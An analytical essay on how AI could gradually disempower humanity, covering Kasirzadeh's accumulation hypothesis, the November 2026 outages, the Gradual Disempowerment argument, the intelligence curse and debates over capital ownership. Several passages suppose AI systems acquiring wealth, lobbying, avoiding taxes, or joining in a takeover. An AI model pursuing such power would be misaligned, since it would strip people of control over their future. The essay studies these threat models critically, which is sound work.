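
Suppose a strong earthquake has a 1 per cent chance of striking a town of 10,000 people each year and would kill half of them. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000, or 50 a year. If the town strengthens its buildings so that the earthquake would kill only 5 per cent, the expected number falls to 5 a year, even though the earthquake is just as likely.

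Liu and colleagues thought research on existential risk had focused too much on hazards. Historical studies suggest that even small external shocks can destabilise a vulnerable society, while a resilient one may survive a cataclysm. Liu and colleagues made an exception for a few extreme hazards against which no amount of resilience would help, such as a physics experiment that made the surrounding region of space uninhabitable. The superintelligence that Bensinger and colleagues fear would be close to this extreme.

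AI can make the world more vulnerable to other hazards. Liu and colleagues worried that unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda might damage international cooperation so badly that countries could no longer deal with climate change or engineered diseases. But AI could reduce some risks too. Better surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, although it could also help a totalitarian government or reveal the location of hidden nuclear weapons, which would weaken deterrence.

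In this formula, doubling the vulnerability doubles the risk. Kasirzadeh's argument depends on a threshold beyond which a society suddenly becomes unable to recover, and on how vulnerability changes over time, but the formula includes neither.

### A simple model of resilience

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a society's resilience starts at its maximum of 100. AI-related damage removes 5 points a year, and repair restores 3. Repair includes anything that makes society sturdier again, such as fixing software, retraining workers or reforming a regulator. A shock larger than the remaining resilience destroys the society.

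After *t* years, resilience is 100 − 2*t*. It reaches 60 after 20 years, so the society can survive a shock of size 60 until then but not afterwards. A shock of size 30 becomes fatal after 35 years. A shock of size 110 would be fatal from the start, which makes it a decisive risk.

If repair rises to 6 points a year, it exceeds damage, so resilience stays at 100 and a shock of size 60 never becomes fatal. The table keeps damage at 5 points a year and changes only the repair rate.

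| Points repaired each year | Years until a shock of size 60 becomes fatal |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 |
| 4.5 | 80 |
| 5 or more | Never |

Two researchers could therefore agree on how much harm AI does each year and still disagree about whether it leads to catastrophe. A list of AI's harms does not settle the question, because it leaves out how resilient society is to them.

The repair rate may not stay constant, either. Kasirzadeh argues that accumulated damage reduces society's capacity to correct itself. Suppose that each year society can restore resilience equal to 6 per cent of what it has left. At 100 it can restore 6 points, more than the 5 lost to damage. In this version there is a tipping point at about 83, below which society restores less than 5 points a year and resilience keeps falling even if nothing else goes wrong. A crisis that cut resilience to 80 would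 look survivable at the time, but resilience would drop below 60 about 34 years later and reach zero about 22 years after that.

People might instead respond to damage by repairing more. Governments can pay for a sturdier grid after a blackout, or set stricter rules for banks after a financial crash. If that response is strong enough, it limits the damage and there is no tipping point.

### Thresholds and past recoveries

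Nobody knows what today's resilience would be on such a scale, or where a tipping point would lie. Kasirzadeh writes of critical thresholds but leaves setting them to other work. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because whenever society survives a shock, a supporter can say that it has not reached the threshold yet.

Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and answers that a realistic account has to be complex. The paper proposes better monitoring and computer simulations. A simulation would still need figures for damage and repair, which researchers lack.

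To be testable, the hypothesis would need a specific measure, such as how long power companies take to restore supply after comparable storms, or how many people follow official instructions in an emergency. It would gain support if these measures worsened most in the places where AI had done the most damage and other differences between places could not explain the pattern. Steady or improving measures would count against it.

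A more basic objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic only partly supports this reply. It showed how far a shock can spread, but most economies were growing again in 2021, helped by vaccines distributed through the same connections that had spread the virus.

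Past recoveries are weaker evidence than they look, because ruined countries could often get help from others. Western Europe rebuilt after 1945 partly with American money and goods, but after a worldwide collapse nobody could send such aid. But critics object that such scenarios leave out people's resistance to the harms, which could raise the repair rate.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of technology failures in November 2026 shows damage and repair on a small scale. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others.

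Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November. An update in July had introduced a defect that, under heavy traffic, could freeze the servers connecting people to their email. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they focused on less powerful machines. In November, nearly 14 per cent of the servers' capacity was out of use, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved onto the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), this combination would have been harmless without the defect.

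When one server froze, its traffic moved to the next, which then froze too. Within two hours more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding. The automated recovery system could not handle such a broad failure, and waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted. Engineers had to write a new update, and email was disrupted for most of a day.

The sociologist Charles Perrow called failures like this "normal accidents". His theory, summarised in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), is that minor faults in complex, tightly connected systems can interact in unforeseen ways and cause a catastrophe, even if each part seems to work as intended.

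On 13 November new equipment overloaded older parts of the US air traffic network. The FAA stopped most departures for about five hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years, but more than 3,000 flights landed safely, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration blames 'overloaded' systems for ground stop* (2026). Operators cancelled about 12,000 flights afterwards, some of them for other reasons. CBS News reported in *Flights expected to return to normal by Sunday night* (2026) that the FAA expected normal service by the night of 15 November.

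On 16 November a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments and caused online delays at several large US banks. The next day an internal update interrupted some of Apple's services, and the NSA's classified network went offline during maintenance.

Officials found no evidence of a common cause. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the outages were "separate service outages", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage, and the FAA's new AI system had no connection to the equipment that failed, so the outages are not an example of the correlated automation failure that Christiano described. JPMorgan's bug did affect other banks, and Microsoft's outage disrupted organisations that use its software. But the published accounts do not link the failures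 at Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA to one another, whereas in the perfect storm one crisis sets off the next.

Clayton said officials had worked hard to establish that the outages were separate, but outsiders cannot easily check this. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, found that no federal agency had published an account that examines the failures together. The board that used to review major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, and all three reviews it completed concerned security flaws or hacking rather than accidental outages.

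AI may have contributed indirectly. It had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and Clayton blamed the NSA's outage on the repairs that followed. In the model's terms, repairs sometimes cause damage. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that people can now detect flaws much faster but cannot correct them as quickly. Discovery leaves more known flaws for attackers to use while repairs lag behind, though it does not itself make software weaker, because most of the flaws already existed.

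There were also signs that failures lead to repairs. The FAA disabled the function suspected of causing the failure on more than 60 other routers, the devices that direct network traffic, and paused further installations. A Republican and a Democrat in Congress introduced a bill to create an investigations board. Neither response shows that repairs will happen as fast as damage over decades, and one month of outages is too short a period to establish a trend.

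### Why larger shocks are different

Each organisation recovered while nearly everything around it still worked. Microsoft's engineers had electricity, and stranded passengers could pay for hotels. A much larger shock could destroy what repairs depend on. A country with 20 spare electrical transformers can fairly quickly replace 10 lost in a storm. If it loses 200, it has to wait for factories to make the other 180, and those factories may have no power.

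We also learn little from a society's survival about how much resilience it has left. In the model, a society with a resilience of 100 and one with a resilience of 30 both survive a shock of size 20, but only the first would survive a shock of 60.

Recovery time could be more informative. In the version where society repairs 6 per cent of its remaining resilience each year, it takes about six years to recover from 95 to 100, but about sixteen from 90. Increasingly slow recoveries from similar shocks over the years would give some warning of a tipping point. They would not show how society would fare after a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which could kill many of the people who do the repairs.

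The largest shocks are too rare for a good record to be very reassuring. A society with a 1 per cent chance of an unsurvivable shock each year would still have a 61 per cent chance of getting through 50 years without one, compared with 95 per cent if the annual risk were 0.1 per cent. Fifty years of survival would therefore do little to show which risk the society faced, yet its chance of destruction over the following century would be 63 per cent at the higher risk and 10 per cent at the lower.

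## Institutions that no longer need people (2025)

Kasirzadeh's perfect storm ends with a shock that society cannot survive. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could permanently lose control of their future without any such shock, even if every AI system did what its owners asked. They think institutions serve people largely because they need people to do the work, a reason that disappears if AI does the work instead.

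Critch's production web described companies that no longer needed people. *Gradual Disempowerment* extends this idea to states and to culture, meaning the ideas, stories and habits that people pass on. In *Position*, a shorter version for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn that people's loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible".

### The argument in six claims

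The paper's case consists of five premises and a conclusion:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people's interests today, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and buying, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the institutions may drift away from what people want.
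4. Institutions already reward some conduct that harms people, and AI can pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so if one of them stops serving people, the others become more likely to follow.
6. People could therefore lose their influence over all three, perhaps for good. In the extreme case they could not even keep themselves alive, and either outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

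Wars and pollution are exceptions to the claim that institutions serve people, but over the past two centuries people have become far more numerous, richer and longer-lived. The premises describe tendencies, so someone could accept all five and still think other forces would stop the drift. The argument also depends on AI being able to replace people in nearly every role.

### Explicit control and implicit alignment

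People control an institution explicitly when they act to change it, for example by voting out a government, no longer buying from a company or complaining to a regulator. Implicit alignment doesn't require people to act this way, because an institution that depends on their work has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, whatever its leaders think of them.

Suppose a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects can spend $50 million a year on schools. Educated workers earn more and pay $80 million more in tax, so he builds the schools and gains $30 million. Then AI takes over most jobs, and the same schools bring in only $10 million in extra tax. He can now save $40 million a year by closing them, so his subjects lose their schools even though he is no crueller than before. In a democracy, parents could vote to keep the schools open, but they would have to win that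 vote every time, and the government would now have a financial reason to close the schools, where it once had one to keep them open.

Kulveit and colleagues think people easily overlook implicit alignment because no large society has ever been without it. Explicit control, such as voting, also gets much of its force from implicit alignment. A government that ignores an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse to fire. If AI systems run the factories and the army, people can still vote, but they have much less leverage over a government that ignores the result.

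David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said he would be more afraid of a human government that didn't need him than of a machine government that did. This differs greatly from the fear of AI takeover, in which everything depends on whether people or machines are in charge.

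Being needed gives people only limited protection, though. Slave owners fed their slaves because they needed them, but did not free them. Many countries also look after pensioners whose labour nobody needs. Pensioners have votes and working relatives, so their example does not show what would happen if nobody worked, but it suggests that explicit control can give people considerable protection even without economic need.

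### Why companies would stop employing people

As in the production web, competition pushes companies to replace people even if nobody wants a world without human workers. Kulveit and colleagues point to three more pressures. Once an AI system can do a job, its owner can copy it thousands of times, whereas every new employee has to learn the work. Employment law protects workers and makes them more expensive, and governments are slow to write equivalent rules for AI. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which would make human workers scarcer and less skilled and speed up their replacement.

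Economists often reply that there will always be some wage at which it pays to employ a person. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but thinks the trouble of employing people could outweigh what they produce, just as companies would not want to hire 12-year-olds for a dollar an hour even if it were legal. He expects that letting people make important decisions will come to look irresponsible, like a hospital choosing a human surgeon over a safer machine.

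*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on what happens to ordinary people when AI can do their jobs, describes how a large office-based company might replace its staff with AI, from the bottom up. The company first hires fewer school-leavers and graduates, because that saves money without anyone losing a job. It then uses a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse to dismiss the junior staff who remain. Better systems later replace managers, and eventually the board may decide that its AI understands the company better than the chief executive does. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement". They consider the last stage their most speculative, and expect regulation, unions and sceptical managers to slow the process in some industries.

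### Wages that rise and then collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* illustrates what could happen to pay with a simulated wage curve that rises at first, then collapses some time before machines can do every job. Kulveit and colleagues based the curve on an economic model from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* by Korinek and Suh (2024). Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task a person can.

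In the model, work consists of many small tasks that differ in complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for another, so the supply of human labor limits production as long as some tasks require people, which keeps wages high. Automation can raise wages for a while, because cheaper and more plentiful machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. But workers whose tasks are automated also have to compete for the tasks that are left.

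People stop being scarce once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is the amount of labour, measured so that a unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. Korinek and Suh start their simulation with K = 4.6, L = 1 and machines able to do about 61 per cent of tasks. The threshold is then 4.6 / 5.6, or 82 per cent. Beyond it, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of machinery, although people alone can still do 18 per cent of the tasks. If the amount of capital never changed, reaching that point would raise output by about 31 per cent and cut wages by about 64 per cent.

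In practice companies would invest in more machines, which would raise the threshold. Doubling the capital would raise it to 90 per cent. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, and Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for this.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 per cent a year | They keep rising |
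| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly learn many tasks but never all of them | They collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

The periods of 5 and 20 years come from a range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that the results mean fast automation can lower wages even if machines never take over every task.

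The simulation shows what follows from certain assumptions and does not forecast wages. Both AGI scenarios assume that human work has a maximum complexity and that machines will pass it within a set time. If some work always remains beyond machines, and automation is slow enough for investment to keep up, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic" jobs, such as those of priests and judges, which a society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing.

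Falling wages do not make people poor in this model, because it treats the whole population as a single household that owns all the capital. In the baseline AGI scenario, the economy grows by 18 per cent a year after wages collapse, and the household gets the proceeds. In reality, many people own almost nothing and depend on their pay. The simulation supports the claim that AI could make human labour nearly worthless, but whether people would then be poor depends on who owns the machines and whether those owners can keep them.

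### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

Until recently, every idea needed people to think of it, remember it and pass it on, so ideas that destroyed the people who held them tended to disappear. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as opposed to both violence and sex. A crusade against them also contributed substantially to their disappearance. Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture's dependence on people has helped keep it roughly in line with human interests, and that this dependence will weaken as AI systems write, recommend and discuss more of what people read and watch.

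A harmful idea that would die out among people could keep spreading if AI systems also promoted it. Suppose a dangerous diet makes its followers so ill that every 1,000 of them persuade only 800 others before they give up or die. The next group persuades 640, and the diet fades away. Now suppose that chatbots and automated accounts, which do not get ill, also promote the diet and bring in another 300 people for every 1,000 followers. Each group is then 10 per cent larger than the one before, and the diet spreads even though it is just as harmful.

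This can happen without anyone intending it. AI can produce entertainment cheaply and adapt it to each viewer, and an AI companion is available at any hour. Incentives already reward material that people regret watching. According to Duvenaud, many clickbait producers know their work is poor and many viewers wish they had spent the time on something else, but a producer who makes something better loses the audience. Giving each producer an obedient AI system would not change that incentive, and might help them all follow it more efficiently.

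When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it tried to retire an older model, GPT-4o, but many users were so strongly attached to GPT-4o that the company could not ignore their protests. Duvenaud regards this as an early sign that people will campaign for resources to go to AI systems, although he agrees that it was not itself a case of disempowerment, because the users wanted the model and got it.

The old constraint on harmful ideas was never very strong. Smoking spread around the world because it usually kills people long after they have taught others to smoke. People also choose what to watch, and as long as they have money, somebody will make things they like. Duvenaud accepts that such a market could survive, but thinks it would be a small part of a culture that AI systems mostly produced for one another. That would require AI systems with lasting beliefs and purposes of their own, which takes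 the argument beyond chatbots and recommendation software. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, called culture the least developed part of the theory.

### Governments without taxpayers or soldiers

Modern states need their citizens to pay taxes and to work as clerks, police officers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce all these needs. AI companies could pay most of the tax, and AI systems could process claims, watch the streets and operate weapons. A government would have good reasons to accept each change, since automated offices cost less and a country that kept human soldiers might lose to one that replaced them.

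Duvenaud thinks that being economically needed protects people's everyday freedoms as well as their incomes. He believes the Canadian government ended its COVID-19 lockdowns sooner than some health officials wanted because it needed people to go back to work. Canadian lorry drivers who objected to a vaccine rule during the pandemic used their lorries to block the capital's streets for weeks, and he points out that protesters in an automated economy would not have lorries.

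Citizens without jobs might have more time and more reason to protest. If their whole income came from the state, they could increase it only by campaigning for more, often at the expense of some other group. Duvenaud expects governments to respond by restricting protest, and fears that any that refused would become too unstable to compete with other countries. Wiblin is not sure that international rivalry would be that fierce, or that a population with money and votes would accept the restrictions. If other countries posed little threat, a government could tolerate the disorder, and this part of the argument would be much weaker.

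### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can remove a government that neglects them. A rentier state gets most of its money from a natural resource, so it has less reason to invest in its citizens. It needs enough roads and workers to get the oil to a port, but an extra school adds little to its income. Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for the same loss of incentive in countries and companies that get their income from AI.

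They apply this argument to the common belief that some jobs are safe because people will always want a person to do them. A state that no longer needs educated workers has little reason to pay for schools, and parents without work cannot pay for them either. Teachers could lose their jobs even if parents preferred them and no machine was better at teaching.

The curse could be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, so a sensible ruler has a reason to develop other industries, which need skilled people. A ruler with oil money also still needs officials and soldiers, who might turn against him, but AI might replace them. Drago and Laine add that states compete, so a country that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its citizens might fall behind one that did not.

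Part of this is measurable. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent. Drago and Laine propose watching for other countries' budgets to start resembling those of Norway and Saudi Arabia. That would show where governments get their money, but not how they treat their people. Norway, for example, is among the best places in the world to live, which Drago and Laine attribute to the strong democracy and honest civil service it had before it found oil. The wider record of oil states is also mixed.

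Drago and Laine expect people to keep owning and directing the most powerful organisations, at least for a while, so they mainly describe power concentration. Kulveit and colleagues also consider it possible that nobody, not even the people at the top, will control states and markets. Duvenaud thinks this difference matters less than it might seem, because a dictator who doesn't need citizens has as little reason to look after them as a machine has.

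### How one domain defeats remedies in another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies with enough economic power can shape both policy and public opinion, and so weaken the institutions that might correct them. That could make it harder for voters to fix an economy that neglects people by electing a government that taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income.

Suppose the government of the imaginary country proposes such a tax. The AI companies already pay most of its revenue, so when they threaten to move their data centres abroad, ministers have to listen. The companies hire the best lobbyists, whose AI systems can answer every clause of the bill in detail overnight. Most voters get their news through assistants that the same companies run, and the assistants describe the tax as a danger to growth. Parliament passes a weaker version. The companies keep more of their profits, so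 they have more to spend when the next bill comes. Every step is ordinary lobbying, and the AI systems are working as intended.

Even a successful remedy can create a new dependence. If the state replaces lost wages with a monthly payment, people no longer have an independent income when they come into conflict with the state. A government strong enough to control the largest AI companies is also harder for its citizens to control. People then rely on the state instead of the economy, and they are protected only as long as the state continues to serve them.

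But these connections can also help people. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, changes in public opinion led governments to ban child labour and break up monopolies, although factory owners and monopolists had plenty of money to spend on politics. The strongest influence at the time spreads to the other domains, so the argument requires companies to gain their hold over politics and opinion before voters become alarmed enough to act. If unemployment rose quickly while people's votes still had an effect, they might react in time. A slow decline gives people longer to respond but less reason to do so in any particular year.

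### From relative to absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people can grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks, as happened to Bostrom's hobbyists. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues apply this distinction to culture and the state as well. Under relative disempowerment, people might enjoy better entertainment than ever but have little influence on which ideas spread, and the state might provide excellent hospitals while elections changed nothing. Under absolute disempowerment, culture would work against people's interests in ways they could not resist, and the state would stop protecting them or take what they needed to live.

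Kulveit and colleagues believe that permanent relative disempowerment is already an existential catastrophe. If they are right, their conclusion does not depend on anyone going hungry. Readers who are less sure will see most of the danger in the later steps, from relative to absolute disempowerment and then to extinction. Those steps require four further premises, and the paper supports some of them much better than others.

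**Something essential becomes scarce.** The paper's explanation is that AI-run businesses outbid households for land and energy, which machines may use more productively than people do. It does not estimate how large the machine economy would have to become for this to happen. Duvenaud imagines a long and comfortable period in which most goods become very cheap, followed by competition for land or energy once the economy has doubled enough times. That period might not be so long, because at the 18 per cent annual growth in the baseline AGI scenario, an economy doubles about every four years and grows roughly a thousandfold in 42 years, although its use of land and energy need not grow as fast. Korinek and Suh find that if some input such as minerals is in fixed supply, growth can slow to a halt and wages do even worse.

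**Necessities become more expensive faster than people's incomes grow.** Suppose a household spends 20 per cent of its income on food, housing and heating. If those costs rise 3 per cent a year faster than its income, they will take up all of it after about 54 years. If its income keeps pace with them, the household can still afford necessities, however small its share of the economy becomes. Drago and Laine write at length about why wages might fail to keep pace, but much less about income from property. They cite a guess by the economist Matthew Barnett that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. But people would starve on such wages only if they had no savings, investments or public support.

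**Nobody protects people's share.** Here the paper relies on its argument that states will stop needing citizens and that failures in one domain spread to the others. Duvenaud adds that other members of a future society might come to see a family living on an acre of land as "criminally decadent", because the same energy could support millions of virtual beings who seemed more deserving. He compares this to property taxes, which already push some older people out of houses larger than they need. But he told 80,000 Hours that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small, permanent income.

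Wiblin asked why people could not reserve part of the Earth for themselves, since the rest of the solar system would offer machines far more. Duvenaud compared humanity to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government that cared about monkeys could protect the jungle. Without one, whoever lives at the jungle's edge gains by clearing a little more of it, even if there is plenty of land elsewhere. Duvenaud therefore suspects that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, but this also frightens him because a bad world government could be just as permanent.

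**The deprivation reaches everyone and never ends.** Kulveit and colleagues argue only briefly for extinction, saying that people without any influence might be unable to secure even their own survival. But poverty does not usually kill a whole population. Some people would own valuable assets, and others would grow their own food. For everyone to die, something would have to take the last farmland or make the planet uninhabitable, as the production web does when it uses up the oxygen. A civilisation entirely indifferent to people might do this, but the paper does not show that indifference would go so far everywhere.

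Someone who gave each of these premises a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of relative disempowerment leading to extinction at about 24 per cent. The figures are invented, and other routes to extinction would raise the total risk, but the calculation shows why a person could find the early part of the paper convincing and still doubt its conclusion.

Duvenaud expects people to lose some of their influence gradually, perhaps until machines do much of the work of the armed forces, and then to lose the rest quickly in a coup or an AI takeover. He thinks this is more likely than a slow slide to extinction. If he is right, gradual disempowerment matters mainly because it makes a sudden loss of control easier, and the premises about land and energy matter much less.

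He puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, whether sudden or gradual, at 70 to 80 per cent. By doom he means a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether or not everyone is dead. He said the figure would be only 5 or 10 per cent if he thought a future of flourishing, competing machines was valuable in itself. Most of his estimate therefore reflects a judgement about what is worth preserving, so people who agree with him about what is likely to happen could give very different numbers.

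### Proposed countermeasures

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that researchers begin by measuring how much influence people and AI systems have in the economy, culture and politics, to spot warning signs early. One of them, Deger Turan, runs the forecasting platform Metaculus and is helping to develop a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Influence is hard to measure because it means changing what happens, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The number of people in work is easy to count, but Duvenaud says it might not show how much influence people have, since they could keep their jobs and have no say in anything important.

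Duvenaud is also working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of the GPT models, on language models trained only on text from before a certain year, such as 1930. If a forecasting method lets such a model predict the headlines of 1940, researchers would have some reason to trust the same method when a present-day model uses it to predict the headlines of 2035. Duvenaud hopes that forecasts of particular policies' effects could persuade rival governments to act together. So far the project is small, and information about later events keeps getting into the training text.

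Other proposals would limit AI's influence directly. Governments could require human oversight of important decisions and tax AI revenues at progressive rates, and people could develop social norms that favour human judgement. These measures face the competitive pressures the paper describes. Human oversight also means very little if an official approves a thousand AI decisions a day. A tax depends on the government still being willing to collect it and spend it on people, so it would be much easier to introduce before AI companies dominate the economy.

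People could also strengthen their own influence. Kulveit and colleagues recommend more robust democratic procedures, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates to represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow. Drago and Laine focus more on what engineers choose to build. They want AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and that answers to individual users. They also want better defences against engineered diseases and cyberattacks, partly because fear of such attacks gives governments a reason to centralise control of AI. Their approach would preserve people's bargaining power for a time, but only while a person with AI can do something valuable that AI alone cannot.

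The most ambitious proposal is research into "ecosystem alignment", which would study how to keep a whole civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems serving human interests. Existing alignment research mostly concerns one AI system and the people who direct it, and Kulveit and colleagues think succeeding at that would not be enough. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

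## Whether aligned AI and human ownership would keep people in control

Tom Davidson, who studies how people could use AI to stage coups, objected to *Gradual Disempowerment* in some rough notes. He argued that if people still own the machines after AI has taken their jobs, and the machines do what their owners want, somebody is still in charge, so it is hard to see how humanity as a whole could lose control. He thinks the most convincing versions of the paper's argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding nearly all the power. Jan Kulveit disagreed in equally rough notes, provided that "aligned" has its ordinary meaning. In that sense, an aligned AI system is roughly one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well.

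### Income from capital

Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, and likewise finds that labour's share of national income falls towards zero. But people would still own the factories and data centres. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they earn wages, competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, because they are so easy to copy, leaving them little to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

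Owners would not need to understand such an economy, because they could ask AI to invest for them. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that if everyone has about equally good AI advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate, so everyone's share of total wealth stays fixed. If so, humanity as a whole would keep its share too.

Kulveit doubts that people could keep a representative stake in such a fast-changing economy. He relies on an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Most of the growth came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways. Many new firms started with small loans and grew by reinvesting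 their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy a share. Index funds have a similar gap today because they hold established companies and miss most start-ups.

Millidge adds that owners can't capture all the gains even from what they own. Suppose an investor rents a machine to an AI-run workshop for $100 a day, believing this is all the workshop can earn with it. The workshop finds a better use for the machine and earns $150 a day. It keeps the extra $50 and eventually buys its own machines. To prevent this, the investor would have to know in advance what the machine was worth to each customer, which is hardest when the economy is changing quickly.

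But the workshop's savings are a loss to humanity only if no person owns the workshop. One reader of Millidge's essay argued that aristocrats would have kept their share if a matching share of industrialists and workers had worked to enrich them. Reliably aligned AI systems would serve human owners in this way. Millidge's argument is therefore strongest if AI systems can legally own property or if they serve their owners imperfectly.

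Another reply to Davidson pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But these restrictions apply to AI systems at least as much as to people. They move wealth towards people with access to the best investments, as Davidson expects.

### Property rights and the state

Ownership is worth little unless somebody enforces it. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit observes that a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company, ultimately backed by the state's monopoly on violence. If everyone lived on dividends or tax revenue, people would depend on the state more than they do now, while the state would no longer need their work. Davidson replied that property already depends entirely on the state. But people who lose their savings today can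 still earn a wage, whereas people who live entirely on investments could lose everything at once.

Guive Assadi is more optimistic. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that people could live entirely on income from property even if AI systems had no use for their labour. AI systems that owned property would want property to be secure, and taking it from people might disrupt capital markets in general. This protection would fail if AI systems could take human property without making their own less secure, for instance under a law that applied only to people.

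Assadi's proposal also requires people to let AI systems own wealth. Davidson would want a human to be the ultimate owner of any AI-run company unless there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of corporation for AI agents, considers the objection that successful ones would accumulate resources and disempower people. It proposes taxing them and relying on people's power to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit expects that power to weaken, so this answer depends on a premise he disputes.

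### When AI wealth grows faster than human wealth

An invented example shows how much a tax could do. Suppose AI systems control 1 per cent of the world's wealth with no human beneficiary, and people own the other 99 per cent. AI-controlled wealth grows by 30 per cent a year and human wealth by 20 per cent. The ratio of AI wealth to human wealth starts at 1/99 and rises each year by a factor of 1.30 / 1.20, or about 1.083. The two are equal after

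ln 99 / ln 1.083 ≈ 57 years.

If a tax takes half of the AI systems' annual gains, their wealth grows by only 15 per cent a year. The ratio is then multiplied each year by 1.15 / 1.20, or about 0.958, so the AI share shrinks.

| Years | AI share without the tax (%) | AI share with the tax (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 57 | 49 | 0.1 |

Any tax that took more than a third of the gains would be enough, so the rate Davidson suggests is well above the minimum. But the government would have to keep collecting it. For the first 20 years, the AI share is so small that voters might see little reason to tax it. After 40 years, untaxed AI systems would control a fifth of the world's wealth and could spend some of it on lobbying. They might also avoid the tax by recording their own consumption as a business expense, which Davidson acknowledged as a distinctive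 way the economy could shift towards AI systems' preferences.

The example assumes a gap of ten percentage points without explaining it. If people and AI systems both earn a 30 per cent return, the gap could arise because people spend a third of their gains while AI systems reinvest everything. People would then be choosing to fall behind, as Bostrom's hobbyists did. If AI systems earn higher returns, a supporter of Kulveit's view has to explain why people with equally good AI advisers could not earn the same.

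People would also get much richer. At 20 per cent a year, their wealth would grow more than 30,000-fold in 57 years, even without the tax. They would have lost half of their economic influence, but they could still easily pay for food unless its price rose even faster than their wealth.

### A few people or nobody

Davidson agrees that AI could leave most people without economic power, but he thinks that power would become concentrated among a small number of shareholders, executives and officials. In total disempowerment, even these people would lose control, and no human could change course. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* gives good reasons to expect power concentration but few to expect it to turn into total disempowerment.

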